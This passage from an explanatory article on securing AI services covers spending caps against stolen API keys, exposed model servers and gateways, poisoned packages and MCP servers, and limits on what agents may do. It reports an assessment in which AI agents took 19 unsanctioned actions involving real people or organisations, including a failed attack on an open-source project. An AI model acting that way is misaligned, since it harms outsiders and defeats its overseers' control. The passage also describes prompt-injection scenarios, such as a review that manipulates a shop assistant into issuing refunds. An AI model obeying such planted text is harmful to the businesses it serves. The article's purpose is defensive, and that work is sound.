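| $1,000 a day for 21 days | $21,000 | $21,000, if the owner's own use stays below $4,000 a day |

The first row applies when all eight hours fall on one day. A theft that began just before the cap reset at midnight could cost $10,000 in under five minutes.

To catch slow thefts, the owner also has to compare usage with the account's normal pattern. Auth0, which makes login software, suggests recording measures such as the usual number of requests and tokens. Giving each program its own key helps, because a rise too small to notice in the total usage of a heavy user such as METR may stand out on a single key.

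Caps can fail in several other ways:

- **Late billing data.** If the system learns about spending an hour late, Jet Night's thief could spend $130,000 before a $5,000 cap took effect.
- **Too many keys.** If the cap applies to each key, an intruder who creates 20 keys can spend $100,000 a day. The account as a whole needs a cap too.
- **Counting requests instead of cost.** A limit of 2,500 calls stops Jet Night's thief at about $5,000, but calls that cost $20 each would bring the total to $50,000.
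- **Administrator rights.** An intruder with enough rights may raise the cap or remove it.

To guard against the last of these, a company can control the cap from a separate account and require a second person to approve any increase. An administrator of the cloud project where the models run could not then change the cap alone.

Caps can also harm the owner, because the product stops answering customers once a thief uses up the allowance. Separate caps for testing and for the live product would at least prevent a stolen test key from taking the shop's assistant offline. METR discovered that some keys can't be capped, and owners of those keys have to rely on monitoring alone.

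For agents, the cap should also cover the operations that a request sets off. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can lead to dozens or hundreds of them. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on the number of steps, and "circuit breakers" that stop abnormal use automatically. These controls also help when nobody has stolen anything and an agent is stuck in a loop.

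### Exposed servers and gateways

Closing exposed endpoints comes next because investigators have reported many attempts to use them but few resulting bills. It is also one of the easiest fixes, so a company that finds an open Ollama server should close it immediately. The server should accept connections only from the machines that need it, and should require those machines to log in.

A login can fail, as METR's did, so the developer should test both whether a correct password works and what happens when the login service is unavailable. A company also needs to look for servers it doesn't know about, since an employee can put one online without telling anyone.

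Gateways need to be updated promptly, but updates can't protect them from a flaw that becomes public before its fix. The flaw in LiteLLM's guardrail tester was public for five days before the fix, so during that time blocking outsiders' access to the gateway was the better protection.

Isolation also means limiting what an intruder can do after getting in. The gateway shouldn't hold passwords for unrelated databases or have broad rights in the cloud account. For AI agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommends separating the agents, the supporting systems and the service that runs the model where possible, and blocking network connections by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

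Updating the software after an intrusion fixes the vulnerability, but the intruder still has the stolen keys. The owner has to check that the intruder hasn't altered the software to copy new keys, as one did on the RAGFlow server, and then replace every key the gateway held.

### Packages and MCP servers

A company can avoid many malicious packages by waiting before installing new releases. PyPI quarantined the poisoned versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes, so a one-day wait would have avoided them. But in April, attacks on the guardrail tester began on the day of the fix, so the same wait would have left a gateway exposed. A sensible rule is to delay ordinary updates but have someone check and approve urgent security fixes sooner.

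Pinning each package to an exact version prevents unexpected changes, and it protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. It can also leave a company with an old flaw if nobody is responsible for later updates.

MCP servers also need a check on what data they can access, because a server that works as advertised may still have access to far more than the agent needs. If the company keeps a list of vetted tools, each approval should apply only to a particular version and set of permissions, since a trustworthy tool can change. Urban VPN's extension, for example, began copying conversations after an ordinary automatic update.

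### What an agent may do without approval

The last control limits the damage when someone does manipulate an agent. David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, argues in a December 2025 post on its blog, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers should rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model and more on fixed rules about what the system can do.

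He recommends a principle that came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. In the invented shop from the beginning, the assistant can issue refunds. Once it has read a stranger's product review, it should lose that ability for the rest of the task, because the stranger has no right to issue refunds. The rule works even if the model treats everything in the review as true. It also rules out some useful products, such as an assistant that reads incoming email and pays the invoices in it without asking.

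Where an agent must keep its permissions, the software can require a person to approve certain actions. If it asks too often, the person will probably stop reading the requests, which makes approval useless. Approving 400 actions a day at 30 seconds each, for example, would take three hours and 20 minutes. It makes more sense to require approval only for payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

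Small payments need a limit on the total as well. If the shop allows refunds of up to $50 without approval, a manipulated assistant could issue 100 refunds of $50, costing the shop $5,000. Approval won't help if the lie used to manipulate the agent also fools the person approving the payment, which could easily happen with a request for a $3 licence fee in the middle of a programming task.

Some experts think the industry already relies too much on approvals. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh each time. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself. That may suit mistakes in code, which a developer can undo, but it is less convincing for cryptocurrency payments, which the sender usually can't reverse.

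### Why few injection losses may not mean low risk

The strongest reason to follow OWASP's order instead is that losses come long after a weakness is discovered. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a website's form. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had adequate protection. Developers had better tools and habits only after a decade of break-ins. He warns that prompt injection could follow the same pattern.

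It might even be harder to fix. Since a language model can't reliably keep instructions and data apart, he thinks developers may never fully solve the problem.

*NIST Just Proved It* (Hollister, 2026) points to the same conclusion. It reports a mathematical proof by the American standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt. Hollister recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, and his employer, Darktrace, sells software that does this. The proof, as he describes it, means that some prompt will always get through, but not that an attacker can find it easily. Guardrails can still stop most attempts, but they shouldn't be the only protection when a product reads strangers' web pages and can access the company's bank account.

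Agents are also gaining permissions. "Excessive agency", meaning that an AI system can do more than it should, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), calls it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity sells protection for agents, but Invicti makes the same observation. An agent with too many permissions can also cause harm without an attacker. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a July 2026 assessment, backed by the British government, which found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations across ten test runs. The most serious was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project.

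These arguments are a good reason to put agent limits first at any company now building an agent with access to money or sensitive data. Permissions are much easier to restrict before customers depend on them. For a company whose only product summarises public documents, a leaked key is still the more urgent problem.

The two orders overlap more than the rankings suggest. OWASP's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the damage. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that a model's credentials should therefore give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to cancel. The same measures limit the loss from a stolen key, so a company can start with them whichever threat it considers worse.

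Government guidance puts similar weight on containment. In guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their permissions. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the guidance as putting "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". In its interim advice of 20 August, the NCSC adds that each agent should have its own identity, with short-lived credentials where possible, and that staff must be able to stop it immediately.

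The NCSC wrote its August advice after AI systems had taken unauthorised actions, not in response to LLMjacking. Someone who applied the advice only to agents could still lose a million dollars through an old administrator key left in a public repository.

### Who pays after a theft

The account owner gets the bill for unauthorised use. Kirk gives the example of a software architect who found a $25,000 charge in April 2026. Neither Kirk nor Help Net Security reports whether a provider later reduced or cancelled any of the bills they mention, so the victims may have paid less than the published amounts.

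If a provider refunded every disputed charge, some customers would be less careful with their keys, and a few might claim that their own use was theft. If it refunded none, it would earn money from stolen use and have less reason to offer hard caps or warn customers early. Splitting the loss according to who could have prevented it seems fairer. A customer who published a key and ignored a warning has a weak case for a refund, while one whose cap the provider failed to enforce has a strong case.

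A refund also costs the provider less than the amount refunded, because list prices include a profit margin. Cancelling a $1 million bill may cost the provider less than losing a large customer. A small developer with an $82,000 bill has less bargaining power, even though the bill could ruin them.

A company should find out before a theft whether its contract makes it liable for all use of its keys, whether the provider treats a spending cap as binding, and how quickly it must report suspicious charges. It should also keep records for longer than AWS's standard 90 days, showing who created each key and where requests came from, so that it can prove in a dispute which use was its own.
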